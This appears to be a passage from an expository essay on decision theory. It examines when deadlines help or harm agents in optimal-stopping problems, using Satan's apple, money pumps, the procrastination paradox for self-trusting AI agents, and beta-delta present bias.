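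Much of this disagreement is about utility. If an agent's utility is the amount of money it has, Bob's stakes are right for any fixed number of rounds. If its utility is the logarithm of that amount, so that each doubling adds the same utility, going broke is infinitely bad and the right stake is 20%. But this more cautious gambler has no best time to stop either. Each round adds about 0.02 to the expected logarithm of his wealth, so if he has to stop betting before he can spend anything, playing one more round is always better than stopping.

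The value of Bob's problem is infinite, which makes it almost useless as a standard for judging policies. Suppose he quits with probability one tenth after each win. He goes broke 87% of the time, but his expected wealth is infinite because the growth factor of 1.2 per round, multiplied by the 0.9 chance of continuing after a win, is 1.08, which is greater than 1. This policy is technically optimal, since its expected value equals the value of the problem. So is any similar policy with a smaller but nonzero chance of quitting, and expected value can't rank them. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* rules out such cases by assuming that some quantity with a finite expectation bounds all the rewards from above.

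### The doubling strategy

Bob's deadline saves him from ruin, but a deadline can also spoil a policy that would have worked. A gambler with unlimited credit bets £1 on a fair coin, doubles his stake after each loss, and stops when he first wins. That win recovers all his losses and leaves him £1 ahead. Since he is certain to win eventually, the policy is worth £1, which is the most the game can pay.

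Now allow him only T tosses. He loses them all with probability 1/2ᵀ, and he then owes 2ᵀ − 1 pounds. His expected gain is

(1 − 1/2ᵀ) × 1 − (1/2ᵀ) × (2ᵀ − 1) = 0.

With ten tosses he has 1,023 chances in 1,024 of winning £1 and one chance in 1,024 of losing £1,023. A later deadline makes the loss rarer but larger, so his expected gain stays zero. A credit limit of £1,023 has the same effect without a deadline, because it forces him to stop after ten losses.

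If we take £1 off every payoff here and add £0.10 for giving up, we get the earlier game in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads.

### When an optimal policy exists

Ferguson's theory gives two conditions that together guarantee that an optimal stopping rule exists. First, the best payoff the agent could have collected with perfect hindsight must have a finite expectation. Second, the payoff from never stopping must be at least as high as the long-run limit of the payoffs from stopping or, if those keep fluctuating, the highest level they keep returning to.

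The wine meets the first condition because no payoff exceeds 1. It fails the second because its payoffs approach 1, while the payoff for never opening it is 0. Bob's gamble meets the second condition because his wealth is bound to reach zero, which is also his payoff if he never stops. It fails the first because with hindsight he would have stopped just before his first loss, and we have seen that the expected payoff from doing so is infinite.

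*Optimal Stopping and Applications* has an example that meets both. You toss a fair coin as often as you like, and when you stop you receive the proportion of heads so far. If you never stop, you receive one half, which is the value the proportion approaches in the long run. So waiting for ever loses none of the long-run value, and an optimal rule exists. The mathematicians Chow and Robbins described a rule worth more than 0.79. A deadline lowers the best possible value, as it should, to 0.5 with one toss allowed, 0.625 with two and 0.667 with three.

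Whether a problem has an optimal policy doesn't determine whether a distant deadline does harm. The next table compares the problems so far with a counterexample from *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, in which stopping at stage n = 0, 1, 2, ... gives a reward of 1/(n + 1) and never stopping gives a reward of 2.

| Problem | Best value with deadline T | Value without a deadline | Best policy without a deadline |
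|---|---|---|---|
| House seller paying 0.02 per offer | rises towards 0.8 | 0.8 | accept the first offer of at least 0.8 |
| EverBetter Wine | T/(T + 1), rises towards 1 | 1 | none |
| Staking everything at 60% | 1.2ᵀ, rises without limit | infinite | no best round to stop |
| Doubling after each loss | 0 | 1 | stop at the first win |
| Stopping pays 1/(n + 1), never stopping pays 2 | 1 | 2 | never stop |

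In the last problem, a deadline for stopping makes the agent worse off by 1 however late it is, because the only good policy is never to stop. Ferguson suggests a gentler deadline for problems in which continuing for ever is useful. At stage T, the agent must choose once and for all between stopping and never stopping. That rule would not make the agent worse off here, so it matters whether a deadline requires the agent to stop or only to decide whether to stop.

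The doubling strategy fails for another reason. Ferguson considers the most that an agent could gain by going on past stage n, compared with stopping at n. Deadlines become harmless as they get later if these possible gains are "uniformly integrable", his first condition holds, and the payoffs from stopping converge to the payoff from never stopping. Uniform integrability means, roughly, that the expected gain must not depend on larger and larger amounts with smaller and smaller probabilities. The doubling gambler violates this condition because after n losses he can recover 2ⁿ pounds by going on, and he reaches that position with probability 1/2ⁿ. The product is £1 for every n, which is the amount a deadline costs him.

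A simpler version of this condition is easier to check. Deadlines become harmless as they get later if the payoff is a reward minus a cost, the cost never falls over time, and the largest absolute value of the reward has a finite expectation. The payoffs from stopping must again converge to the payoff from never stopping. The house seller meets these conditions if he can go back to earlier offers, because the best price so far can't exceed 1 and his costs only rise.

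### Keeping value and collecting it

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, gave a test of optimality that makes clearer what a deadline contributes. It applies when utilities are bounded. At each moment, ask what the rest of the problem is worth to an agent who plans as well as possible from there. A policy is optimal if it passes both parts of the test:

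- No step lowers that value on average.
- The agent eventually collects the value, so that none is left over in the long run.

They called policies that pass the first part "thrifty" and policies that pass the second "equalizing".

While the wine is unopened, the rest of the problem is worth 1. An owner who opens it on day 9 gets 0.9, so he loses 0.1 at that step and fails the first part of the test. An owner who never opens it loses nothing at any step, since the value is still 1 every morning, but he never collects any of it, so he fails the second part by the largest possible margin. No policy for the wine passes both parts. The house seller who accepts the first offer of at least 0.8 passes both, because he never accepts less than the value of continuing and he is certain to sell eventually.

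A deadline guarantees that the second part of the test is met, because on the last day the rest of the problem is worth only what the agent can collect that day, and he has to collect it. An agent who never loses value at any step will therefore do as well as possible under a deadline, but without one he may end up with nothing. The owner who never opens his wine meets only the first part of the test, so this guarantee is the deadline's whole benefit to him.

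### A bottle that can break

Most real bottles, trusts and gamblers don't last for ever, and this is often enough to bring back an optimal policy. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day, including the first, that somebody breaks the bottle. Opening it on day n is now worth

0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

Waiting one more day helps as long as n(n + 2) is less than 99. At n = 9 the two are equal, so days 9 and 10 are equally good, each worth 0.822. For a different daily risk q, the limit is (1 − q)/q instead of 99.

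| Daily chance of breaking | Best day to open | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | day 4 | 0.652 |
| 1% | day 9 or 10 | 0.822 |
| 0.1% | day 31 | 0.939 |
| none | no best day | 1 (no policy reaches it) |

With a 1% risk, the owner who compares today with tomorrow opens the bottle on day 9. This is optimal, whereas the same rule was the worst one without the risk. The value of the unopened wine now shrinks to zero in the long run, and never opening it is also worth zero, so Ferguson's second condition holds.

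A deadline on day 5 now harms an owner who plans well. The best he can do is open the wine on day 5 for 0.792, when he could have had 0.822 without the deadline. A deadline on day 10 or later makes no difference to him. Someone who would never have opened the bottle still gains from the day 5 deadline, but he can no longer defend never opening it by saying that, for any date he might choose, another would be better.

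Mathematically, the risk of breakage is the same as discounting, which means multiplying payoffs by a fixed factor below 1 for each period of delay. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* makes the same point about a burglar who loses all his takings if the police catch him. If the average burglary brings in £1,000 and he gets away with it 90% of the time, he should retire as soon as he has £9,000. At that point another burglary would add £900 on average, but the 10% chance of losing £9,000 would cost him the same amount. Because the risk doesn't depend on his actions or his takings, his expected payoffs are the same as if he were never caught but lost a tenth of his total after each job.

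The burglar has a stopping point because the amount he can lose grows while the amount he can gain from one more job stays the same. In the trust both grow together, so adding a risk of loss may not create a stopping point. If the foundation earns 3% a year and has a 2% chance each year of losing everything, waiting a year multiplies the expected number of treatments by 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.009, so waiting is still always better. With a 4% risk the factor is 0.989, and the foundation should spend the money at once. The threshold is just under 3%, and while both rates stay constant, no later stopping date is ever best. A later date can be best only if something changes over time, for example if returns fall as the fund grows. Carosa takes Franklin's trusts as a lesson in the dangers of relying on public officials to manage money over such long periods, so it isn't obvious whether a real trust's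 risk is above or below the threshold.

A random end can also restore an optimal policy without destroying the bottle. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance that a guest insists on opening it, and the owner then enjoys it at that day's value. The owner should never open it himself, because its value rises every day and the guest will eventually open it. This policy is worth about 0.963, roughly as much as a fixed deadline on day 26. It is worth less than 1 because the guest may come early. Always waiting would have earned the owner nothing without the guest, but it is now the optimal policy.

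### Settling for nearly the best

Without any risk or any guest, the owner can still choose a policy that is nearly as good as possible. He can open the bottle on day 99 if he accepts falling short by 0.01, or on day 999 if he wants to come within 0.001. Whenever a problem has a finite value, some policy comes as close to it as the agent likes. The tolerance is arbitrary, and a smaller one would always give a better result, but he falls short by no more than the amount he chose in advance. This doesn't work for the trust or for Bob, because their problems have no finite value.

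Putting an upper limit on utility would give Bob a best time to stop. If having w pounds has a utility of w/(w + 1) for him, keeping his first pound gives him 0.5, while playing one round has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so he shouldn't play at all. The limit doesn't help the owner of the wine, whose utilities already never exceed 1. Arntzenius and colleagues consider avoiding such puzzles by requiring bounded utilities or by banning decisions with infinitely many options, but they find both ad hoc and would accept them only as a last resort.

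Unlike the deadline, the plan to open the wine on day 99 can fail because the owner reconsiders. On day 99, he can see that day 100 would be slightly better, just as he could when he made the plan. If he was right to accept a shortfall of 0.01 then, he has the same reason to accept it now. But if he starts to compare today with tomorrow, he will wait, and he will have the same reason to wait on day 100. The plan is therefore worth 0.99 only if he doesn't reconsider it, or can't.

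## Agents that cannot bind their later choices

The owner of the wine can always end his problem by opening the bottle. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a puzzle called Satan's apple, in which no single act does this. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She has to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many, but there is no penalty if she takes only finitely many. Either way, she eats the pieces she has taken. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

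Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numbers to the story. The first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and expulsion is worth −10. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered every piece by the end of two minutes.

Eve gets 0 if she takes no pieces, 1 − 1/2ᴺ if she takes the first N and refuses the rest, and 1 − 10 = −9 if she takes them all. The value of the problem is 1, but no policy reaches it, because she can stay only if she leaves some of the apple uneaten.

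Satan argues that Eve should take piece 1. If she takes infinitely many other pieces, she will have to leave anyway, and if she doesn't, one more piece won't make her leave. Either way, taking piece 1 makes her better off by 0.5. Decision theorists say that taking the piece "dominates" refusing it, meaning that it is better whatever else she does. The same argument works for every other piece, and if Eve accepts it each time, she ends up with −9.

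### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose first that Eve has to give Satan a complete list of the pieces she wants. Satan's argument then fails, though it resembles a valid argument that Arntzenius and colleagues give about choosing an outfit for a party. Suppose you have finitely many outfits, so at least one is best, and your green trousers go better than any others with whatever else you might wear. You could improve any outfit without the green trousers by switching to them, so any best outfit must include them.

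Eve can also improve any list that lacks piece 37 by adding it. But she has infinitely many lists to choose from and none of them is best, so she can't conclude that the right list includes piece 37. She should choose a list with a result she likes, such as the first ten pieces, which would give her 0.999.

As with the wine, nothing determines exactly where she should stop. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest only that she take a very large finite number of pieces. Meacham makes this more precise by permitting any choice that falls short of the least upper bound by at most some tiny fixed amount.

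### Choosing one piece at a time

Now suppose Eve decides about each piece as Satan offers it. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself and on how she expects each choice to affect her later ones.

If she can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking only the first million pieces. She then has no decisions left to make, so her position is the same as if she had handed over a list.

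However, her commitment has to be extremely reliable. Suppose that after the millionth piece she has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each further piece, independently of the others. Over infinitely many offers, she is certain to slip infinitely often and lose the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to Jamie Dreier. A commitment that grew stronger over time could still work. For example, if the chance of a slip halved with each piece, she would slip only finitely often, with probability one.

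If Eve can't bind herself, her best choice depends on what she believes she will choose later. If she is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it, since 0 is better than −9.

The case is hardest when she is sure that none of her choices will influence later ones. She can then treat her later choices as fixed, and whatever they are, she does better by taking the piece in front of her. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece, although she can foresee the result. Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because when Satan offers the next one, she is free to change her mind and has good reason to take it.

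They admit that this conclusion can seem unwelcome, and offer a second story to make it easier to accept. Infinitely many advisers sit in separate cubicles, and each decides whether to take one piece, considering only Eve's interests. Adviser 37 knows that he can't affect what the others do. If they take finitely many pieces, taking his as well does no harm, and if they take infinitely many, Eve has to leave anyway and his piece is some consolation. So he takes it, and every other adviser does the same. Eve then has to leave, even though no adviser could have done better for her by changing only his own decision.

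If the advisers think alike, however, adviser 37's refusal would be evidence that the others are refusing too. Evidential decision theory counts this as a reason to refuse, because it ranks each act by what the agent should expect given that she performs it. Arntzenius and colleagues don't accept this reason because they are causal decision theorists, who rank acts only by what they would cause.

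### Cutting the sequence short

If Satan must stop after N pieces, Eve can reason exactly as before. She takes every piece he offers, stays in the Garden and gets 1 − 1/2ᴺ. With ten pieces that is 0.999, compared with −9 when there was no limit. The argument that led her to disaster is now valid for the same reason as the argument about the trousers, because she has finitely many possible lists and the best one contains all N pieces.

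The limit can come very late. If Satan has to stop one second before his two minutes are up, he has time to offer six pieces, and Eve gets 0.984. He would have made infinitely many more offers in the last second.

A limit of ten pieces lowers the value of the problem from 1 to 0.999, which is consistent with the subset proof. If Eve could bind herself perfectly, the limit would leave her slightly worse off, because without it she could commit to twenty pieces. If she can't bind herself at all, the limit makes her better off by 9.999. It is also safer than a commitment that might fail, because after the tenth piece there is nothing left for her to take by mistake.

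Eve's preferences never change. When she reaches piece 1,000,001, she would rather take it than stop at a million, and she had the same preference before Satan offered her anything. The deadline can help her because the problem has no optimal policy and she can't make herself carry out any of the near-optimal ones.

Trumped, from the same paper, has a similar structure. Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven is worth 1 to him and a day in Hell −1, so he accepts. As he is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts this offer and every later one, so he spends every day in Hell and never gets the days in Heaven he has earned. If God limited him to N deals, he would end up ahead by N.

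Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald makes a mistake that Eve doesn't, because he never considers which deals he will accept later. They also point out that the story leaves out what happens if he refuses. If God makes no further offers after a refusal, Donald can save himself by refusing once, just as the wine's owner can by opening the bottle. If God keeps making offers, Donald's position is closer to Eve's.

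### Was Eve irrational?

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve was not irrational, because each of her choices was rational and decision theory judges only choices. They write that agents like her are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." The familiar argument for binding oneself is about cases like Ulysses's, who expected the Sirens to distort his values. Eve's values don't change, but the ability to bind herself would still be worth almost 10 to her.

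Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this is their position. Meacham shows that the principle would also affect several other debates, sometimes to the disadvantage of causal decision theory.

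One of these debates is about Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in them. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box and usually ends up much richer. Evidential theorists argue that this difference in wealth favours their theory.

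Causal theorists have replied with cases in which evidential agents do badly. In a later paper that Meacham discusses, Arntzenius imagines ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidential agent backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and lose $1 than $2. We should expect her to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the prediction, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

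If we accept the Binding Principle, this reply no longer works. An evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so her losses come only from being unable to bind herself and don't count against her theory. Newcomb's problem still counts against causal theory, because the predictor may have filled the box before the agent was born, and then a causal agent sees no point in committing to take only one box. So the principle that excuses causal theory in Satan's apple makes it harder to defend in Newcomb's problem.

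If the principle is right, a theory can also fail to recommend itself without being defective. Before Satan's first offer, causal decision theory ranks the strategy of taking only 100 pieces far above the strategy that a causal decision theorist will actually follow. This apparent defect disappears if Eve can bind herself, so under the principle it doesn't count against the theory.

Meacham's last example, adapted from Reed Richter, contains a deadline. A man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and believes that Death has correctly predicted which city he will go to and will be waiting there. He is tired and thirsty, and if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours, jackals will eat him. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so if he follows causal decision theory, he turns back. The same thing happens on the way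 to Damascus. He goes back and forth for four hours and enters the nearer city only when he has no time to spare.

He could have walked straight to either city. If night had been due in one hour instead of five, he would have had to, and he would have avoided four unpleasant hours without being any more likely to meet Death. So a deadline can help an agent of this kind even in a finite problem, without an endless series of offers. Committing himself to one city would have helped him just as much, so under the Binding Principle his wandering is no objection to causal decision theory.

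These consequences may be surprising, but they don't show that the principle is false. Meacham rejects it because an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and therefore faces a different problem. Her doing well in that problem doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in the one she actually has. He compares the principle with a defence of causal theory that appeals to randomizing. If the man on the road could choose his city by a coin toss that Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving. That would be a great improvement, but only because his situation would be much better. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

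Meacham rejects a more modest excuse, that no theory could have saved Eve without giving her the power to bind herself. He accepts that this would be a good excuse if it were true, but he constructs a counterexample, which he calls "cohesive decision theory". Under this rule, an agent does at each step whatever the best complete strategy requires, with "best" judged by her initial beliefs and utilities. She therefore does what she would have bound herself to do, even though nothing binds her.

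### Judging plans or single choices

Cohesive decision theory is one way to develop the idea that rationality applies to whole plans. On this view, Eve's choices were irrational as a series, even if we can't find a mistake in any one of them. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the idea because people make decisions one at a time. A rule about the whole series would have "no motivational force" for Eve when she has only one piece in front of her and does better by taking it.

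This is a good reply to someone who criticizes the series without saying what Eve should have done differently. It is less effective against Meacham, whose rule gives advice about each choice. An agent who follows the rule has a reason to act on it now, which is that the best strategy requires it. Arntzenius and colleagues would presumably deny that this is a good reason once the strategy no longer serves her ends, and this is their real disagreement with Meacham.

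Judging whole plans also has a drawback, which Meacham acknowledges. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that he will drink if he goes. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory he should go. Under standard decision theory, which takes his likely lapse into account, he should stay at home, and that is surely better advice.

The rule doesn't fully protect Eve either. She has no best strategy, so she may follow any strategy that is close enough to the least upper bound, and there is always one on which she takes the next piece and stops later. Meacham notes that the rule therefore permits her to stop but doesn't require it. If she took every next piece, she would still lose the Garden, and a limit of ten pieces would still save her. Theories of resolute choice, on which an agent should stick to a plan she has made, can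 require her to stop once she has planned to.

Both sides agree that an Eve who follows causal decision theory and can't bind herself gets −9, so the dispute doesn't affect how much the deadline is worth. If Arntzenius and colleagues are right, a deadline can greatly benefit someone who has made no mistake, whereas if Meacham is right, it protects Eve from a fault in the theory she follows. Neither conclusion conflicts with the subset proof, because "take every piece" is a terrible policy whether or not Eve is to blame for following it.

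### Money pumps and sets of bets

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent is glad to make, that leaves her with what she started with but less money. Suppose she prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. She will pay a penny to swap her apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. Philosophers often use such examples to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

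Bartha and colleagues argue that Eve is also vulnerable to a money pump, although her preferences have no obvious defect. For example, suppose Satan charges her a quarter of what each piece is worth. She still gains from every purchase, so she buys them all and pays 0.25 in total. Once she faces expulsion, she would gladly pay another 1 to return the whole apple and stay. She is then back where she began, but has lost 1.25, and Satan can start again.

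They trace the problem to the discontinuity at infinity that also affects the wine, and consider whether it could be solved by binding or by a theory of how an agent's expectations about her own choices change as she deliberates. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because anyone can then be open to exploitation without having irrational preferences.

If a deadline limits Satan to selling ten pieces, Eve makes ten good purchases and keeps what she bought. But a limit of ten trades doesn't stop the fruit trader, whose preferences are circular, from losing threepence in the first three. We could accept Bartha and colleagues' conclusion about endless trades and still think that a money pump that works in three trades reveals something wrong.

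Arntzenius and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent finds favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In one of their examples, a man called Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers Bill Gates an endless list of bets on when that will happen:

- Bet 1 wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes.
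- Bet 2 loses $4 if it comes on toss 1, and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 loses $10 if it comes on toss 2, and wins $21 if it comes on toss 3.

The later bets continue the pattern, and each has a positive expected value. But if Bill takes them all, any win is followed on the next bet by a loss $1 larger, so he is certain to end up $1 down.

If Ivan may offer only the first N bets, taking them all has an expected value of 2 − 1/2ᴺ dollars. Ten bets are therefore worth almost $2 to Bill, even though he still loses $1 about 99.8% of the time. The whole gain comes from the one-in-1,024 chance that the first tails lands on the tenth toss, when he wins $3,069 that he would have lost on an eleventh bet.

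### The button that nobody presses

Satan's apple has no optimal policy, but the procrastination paradox leads to a similar failure in a problem that has a very simple one. An endless chain of agents, one for each day, shares a button that any of them can press. If any of them ever presses it, the outcome is worth 1 to all of them, and otherwise it is worth 0.

Each agent presses the button unless she can prove that a later agent will press it. The first agent knows that the second follows the same rule, so the second will leave the button alone only if she has proved that someone after her will press it. Because the first agent trusts the second's proofs, she can prove that a later agent will press the button either way, and she leaves it alone. The second agent reasons in the same way about the third, and so on down the chain, so nobody ever presses the button.

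The paradox comes from research on artificial agents that modify themselves or build their own successors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the underlying "tiling agents problem", in which an agent tries to make sure that it can trust its future selves to help with its goals. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a model based on formal logic to show that simple approaches to such trust can fail in opposite ways. The agent may put off an important task for ever, or it may be unable to justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

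*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains how an agent can trust too little. A machine may act only when it has verified a certain statement. It builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, but when the assistant reports that it has proved the statement, the machine still can't act on the report. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The machine therefore has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows what the result will be.

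Agents that trust too much can put off pressing the button forever. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories, all of which include the standard axioms of arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true, then none of the theories correctly describes the ordinary whole numbers. They can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which also contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. Roughly, the agents' proof that somebody will press the button some day can then be correct only if that day's number is one of these extra numbers, and no such day ever arrives.

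The first agent has an optimal policy: pressing the button at once achieves 1, the value of the problem. The agents get 0 because of a mistake in their reasoning. Each shows that the button will be pressed if the next agent's trust is well placed, but that trust depends in the same way on the agent after it, so their reasoning never establishes whether any agent will press the button.

If the chain ends on day N, the agent on that day has no successor to rely on, so she presses the button. Every earlier agent can correctly prove that she will, so they all leave the button alone, and the result is worth 1. Unlike the limit on the apple, this deadline doesn't lower the value of the problem. It raises the result from 0 to 1 for agents who would otherwise have trusted one another forever, and makes no difference to an agent who would have pressed the button on the first day.

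A deadline is a less satisfactory fix if pressing the button later is worth less. Suppose a press on day n is worth 0.99ⁿ. If the agents still consider only whether somebody will press the button later, a deadline on day 100 leads to a press on day 100, which is worth 0.37. An agent who compared the outcomes would press it on day 1 for 0.99, because waiting even one more day would reduce the value to 0.98. So agents who take the loss from delay into account don't need a deadline.

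A similar puzzle appears in computer science under the name "procrastinator paradox". In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, a sender has to get one bit to a receiver over a connection that may lose messages, and it should send the bit unless it believes that the receiver will learn it anyway. One solution is to have the sender assume that if it doesn't send the bit now, it never will. It then sends the bit in every round, because all its earlier messages may have been lost. The assumption works like an internal deadline, since the sender treats each round as its last chance.

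### A prize that a deadline destroys

In a footnote to their discussion of Eve, Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case in which a deadline can only do harm. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He can't bind himself, and he is sure that no choice will influence his later ones. On each occasion he reasons that one more "1" can't make the difference between finitely many and infinitely many, so he doesn't mind which he says. He says "0" every time and wins nothing.

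Fred has many optimal policies, the simplest being to say "1" every time. But he can't say "1" infinitely often if he has to stop after N occasions, so any deadline, however late, reduces the value of his problem from the whole prize to nothing. Either a commitment or a deadline could save Eve, but only a commitment could help Fred.

Fred may not even need to bind his later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues think the story leaves out whether he can form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, which would make him more likely to win. If he could have formed this intention and didn't, he was irrational. If he couldn't, or if he formed it and was unlucky, he made no irrational decision.

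A very weak intention would be enough for Fred to win the prize. Suppose it gave him only a one-in-ten-million chance of saying "1" on each occasion, independently of the others. This is the same chance of a slip that ruined Eve's commitment to stop after a million pieces. Over infinitely many occasions, he would say "1" infinitely often with probability one, and so he would win.

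## Present bias: deadlines for people who put things off

Unlike Eve and Fred, many people who put off unpleasant jobs change what they want as time passes. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect virtually everyone asked in February to prefer the seven hours. But they expect that when 1 April comes, most of us will put the work off and accept the extra hour, even though the only change is that the earlier date is now today. These preferences are not dynamically consistent, so they fail one of the subset proof's five conditions.

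### The beta-delta model

The standard model of this pattern adds one number to ordinary discounting. If u is the agent's utility in each period, an agent in period t tries to maximize

u(t) + β × [δu(t + 1) + δ²u(t + 2) + δ³u(t + 3) + …].

The factor δ is ordinary impatience, and on its own it never makes an agent change its mind. The factor β applies once to everything in the future. The agent is consistent if β is 1 and present-biased if β is below 1. In the April example, with δ equal to 1, β reduces the weight of the work equally for both dates when the agent looks ahead in February, so it prefers seven hours to eight. On 1 April, β reduces only the weight of the later work, and the agent puts the work off if β is less than 7/8.

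A present-biased agent's behavior also depends on how it expects to behave later. A sophisticated agent knows it will be just as biased next week, while a naive agent believes it will behave consistently from tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are a mixture of the two. Some people pay to attend alcohol clinics or put money into savings clubs that limit withdrawals, which makes sense only if they expect to be tempted. But people also keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lacked today.

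### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the difference with an employee who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays. She normally goes to the cinema on Saturdays, and the films get better each week, so to write the report she misses a film worth 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the Saturday. The reward for the report comes later and is always the same, so we can ignore it. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1.

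A consistent agent writes the report on the first Saturday, for a cost of 3.

A naive agent compares a cost of 3 today with next week's 5, which feels like 2.5, so he goes to the cinema and plans to write the report on the second Saturday. When that Saturday comes, the cost of 5 is immediate and the following week's 8 feels like 4, so he waits again. On the third Saturday he compares 8 with 6.5 and waits again. He ends up missing the best film, at a cost of 13.

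The sophisticated agent works backwards. She knows she would wait on the third Saturday, because 8 is more than 6.5. So if she hasn't written the report by the second Saturday, she will be choosing between 5 at once and 13 two weeks later. The 13 will feel like 6.5, so she will write the report then. On the first Saturday she foresees this, so she is choosing between 3 now and 5 next week. The 5 feels like 2.5, so she waits and writes the report on the second Saturday.

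Now suppose her employer moves the deadline forward. The next table shows what each agent pays.

| Report due by | Consistent | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Saturday 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saturday 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Saturday 4 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

An earlier deadline always helps the naive agent, but it can hurt the sophisticated one. If the report is due by the third Saturday, she knows that she would put it off on the second and lose 8 on the third. On the first Saturday that loss feels like 4, so she writes the report at once and loses only 3. If the report is due by the second Saturday, waiting means losing 5, which feels like 2.5, so she goes to the cinema on the first Saturday and writes the report on the second. The earlier deadline rules out the loss of 8 that had made her write the report at once.

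A later deadline can have the same good effect. If there were a fifth Saturday with a film worth 21, she would again write the report on the first Saturday. So to tell whether moving a deadline will help someone who knows she is present-biased, we have to know what she would do on each later date, which depends on the whole list of costs.

### Whose judgement counts

Moving the deadline from the fourth Saturday to the third reduces the sophisticated agent's cost from 5 to 3. Whether this makes her better off depends on when she judges it. On the first Saturday, the four possible costs feel like 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5. Under the original deadline she will incur the second, which is the smallest, so by her own standard that day she is already following an optimal policy. The new deadline makes her incur the first instead, so she dislikes it. But she would have welcomed the change if her employer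 had proposed it the day before. All four Saturdays would then have been in the future, and the new deadline would have reduced the cost she felt from 2.5 to 1.5.

A policy's value is judged from the start, but here either of two times could count as the start, and the two rank her options differently. Judged from the day before, her policy wasn't optimal, because it cost 5 and another cost 3. The deadline helped her follow the better policy but didn't lower its cost.

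We could avoid choosing a standard by calling an outcome better only if no self prefers the alternative. This test can't rank the two deadlines, because the first Saturday's self prefers the later one and the second Saturday's self the earlier one. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the test too strict, since one self's objection can outweigh the wishes of nearly every other self. They instead judge outcomes from an imaginary period before the first, in which the agent has nothing to decide and weights all later periods equally.

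There is a reasonable case for judging the deadline by the earlier self's preferences. The earlier self faces none of the costs that day, and on one view, attributed to the economist George Akerlof, an immediate cost looks larger than it is. The self facing that cost would then be the wrong one to ask. But somebody who does care more about tonight than about next Saturday isn't making a mistake, and for her the deadline makes one self better off and another worse off. Siding with the earlier self seems right to me for most chores, but that is a judgement about people and does not follow from the model.

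The naive agent's case is easier to judge, because making his report due by the second Saturday instead of the fourth leaves every self better off. The cost he ends up with feels like 2.5 instead of 6.5 on the first Saturday and 5 instead of 6.5 on the second, and he has no cost left on the last two. But he wouldn't ask for this deadline, because on the first Saturday he already expects to write the report on the second. He would even refuse to have the report due on the first Saturday, because he thinks that would raise his cost by half a unit, when it would in fact lower it by 10.

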